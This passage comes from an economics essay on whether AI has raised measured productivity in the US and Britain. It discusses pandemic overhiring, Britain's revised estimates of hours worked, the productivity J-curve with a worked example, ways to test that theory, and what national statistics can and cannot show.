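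Li got a similar result for 2024 and 2025. Professional services contributed more to growth than before the pandemic, but information, finance and education, which also use a lot of AI, did not speed up.

Luck proposes a different cause, which is that many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. When they later let those workers go, or didn't replace the ones who left, output per hour rose without any new technology. Luck found that hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted where hours slowed or productivity sped up. If he is right, the gain is real but can't continue once firms have shed their surplus staff.

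Luck adds that output growth rose to about 5% a year in the 1990s. Since 2022, by his account, output has grown little faster than in 2013–2019, and productivity growth has risen because labour has grown more slowly. He also writes that hours are now falling, though the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that they rose by 0.4% in 2025.

His industry data stop in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, so they can't rule out a later effect. The third quarter of 2026 looked more like the 1990s, with GDP growing at an annual rate of 4.3% while employers added only 63,000 jobs a month, but it was a single quarter. In February, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics had already concluded that AI was making a large contribution, because information and communication firms were producing more with fewer staff even after they should have finished correcting their pandemic overhiring (Fortune, 2026).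 He may be right, but buying more computing equipment could also have raised output per worker.

Comparing industries can also miss some of AI's effect. A retailer may gain from better stock-control software that its supplier wrote with AI, while reporting in the survey that it doesn't use AI.

### Britain's two sets of hours

British output per hour was 2.5% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with output up 2.0% and hours down 0.5%. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, in *Q3 2026*, mention that the Financial Times has suggested AI may be part of the reason.

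The same release introduced a new way of estimating hours worked. By the new method, British output per hour is 8.8% above its 2019 level, compared with only 3.4% by the old household survey. Both calculations use the same output figures, so the difference comes entirely from the estimates of hours. Over seven years, growth averages 1.2% a year by the new method and 0.5% by the old. That gap of 0.7 percentage points is as large as the American acceleration that Syverson describes.

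### The productivity J-curve

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this Solow's paradox. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, and Fortune (2026) suggests that the country could be early in another surge without people knowing it. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* points out that people recognised the 1990s surge only when it was well under way.

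A delay can arise because firms take time to reorganise. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock argue in their work on the productivity J-curve that the statistics are also wrong in the meantime. Firms have to train people and redesign their work before they benefit from a new technology. This creates a lasting asset, as constructing a building does, but national accounts mostly record the cost and not the asset.

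Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units of goods a year. For three years, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI, and the firm produces only 90 units a year. If the redesign is worth as much as the goods they would have made, true output is still 100, but measured productivity has fallen by 10%. Then the ten return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to 110. Measured productivity rises by 22%, from 90 to 110, although the true increase is 10%.

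TFP is overstated in the later period for a second reason. The redesign reduced output by 30 units. If an asset like this has to earn 20% a year on those 30 units to be worth having, 6 of the 10 extra units are the return on it, and only 4 come from greater efficiency. Statisticians who don't know the asset exists would credit all 10 to TFP. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs too steeply, which gives the curve its J shape.

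Syverson and his co-authors found that, for earlier technologies, national statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade, by more than 10% in total. Slow measured growth therefore doesn't prove that AI is having no effect.

Almost any productivity figures can fit the theory. Slow growth can be taken to mean that firms are still investing, and fast growth that they are reaping the benefits. Testing the theory therefore requires evidence from outside the productivity statistics, and the most direct would be a record of the hidden investment. For 1% of American output to go unmeasured, firms would have to spend over $300 billion a year more than before on training and redesign. For measured growth to be half a percentage point too low every year for ten years, that extra spending would have to keep rising until it reached 5% of output. Surveys of budgets and staff time could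 detect sums this large. If they found much less, the J-curve could explain only a small part of any missing growth.

Another test would follow the firms that reorganised most. Under the theory, they should fall behind similar firms at first and overtake them later. If the ones that invested heavily in the mid-2020s were still no more productive than those similar firms in the late 2030s, the theory would have failed for AI, but its supporters would need to name the date in advance. Researchers could also check whether investors value these firms more highly than their visible assets justify, although share prices also reflect investors' hopes.

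Measured labour productivity in the United States has risen faster than it did in the 2010s, so there is little missing growth to explain so far. Any output that the statistics miss would add to this acceleration.

### What these figures can settle

American output per hour rose by about 9% between mid-2022 and mid-2026, or 2.2% a year. At the pace of the 2010s, it would have risen by about 6%. If AI caused the whole acceleration, it has added roughly 3% to the productivity of the economy, far less than the 14 to 40% that people typically gained in experiments. This is good evidence against applying the experimental gains to all work, unless something else was lowering productivity at the same time or the statistics omit a lot of output.

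However, nobody knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI. The national figures are consistent with AI having added about 5%, if growth would otherwise have slowed to 1% a year, or nothing, if it would have reached 2.2% anyway.

National productivity statistics also omit most of the benefit from free chatbots, which is about 0.3% of GDP if the survey estimate of $97 billion a year is right. The business figures exclude gains in government offices and nonprofit hospitals. The count of hours is incomplete too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes unpaid overtime, but not the evenings that volunteers spend checking false bug reports or the time applicants spend on extra letters.

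Lost trust affects the figures only when it changes what people buy or how long they work. An employer who starts running work trials uses more paid hours, which lowers measured productivity. If a client pays the usual price for a worse report, measured productivity stays the same unless statisticians notice the drop in quality. Lost trust can even raise GDP, as when a household buys software to protect itself from AI-written scams.

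GDP leaves out gains and losses of this kind, so it can't show whether people are better off on balance. It also can't show whether individual gains cancelled out, because the total would be small even if none did. *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly, adds up the gains during the hours people use AI and gets a boost of only 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points over the past year, which it describes as too generous.

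An effect of that size is hard to detect in national data. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of 2024 TFP growth by 0.2 percentage points, according to its *Productivity*. If annual growth typically differs from its average by one point, even a nine-year average is uncertain by about a third of a point. A decade of national data might therefore not show whether workers' gains from AI added up in full or were wiped out by rivalry and extra checking.
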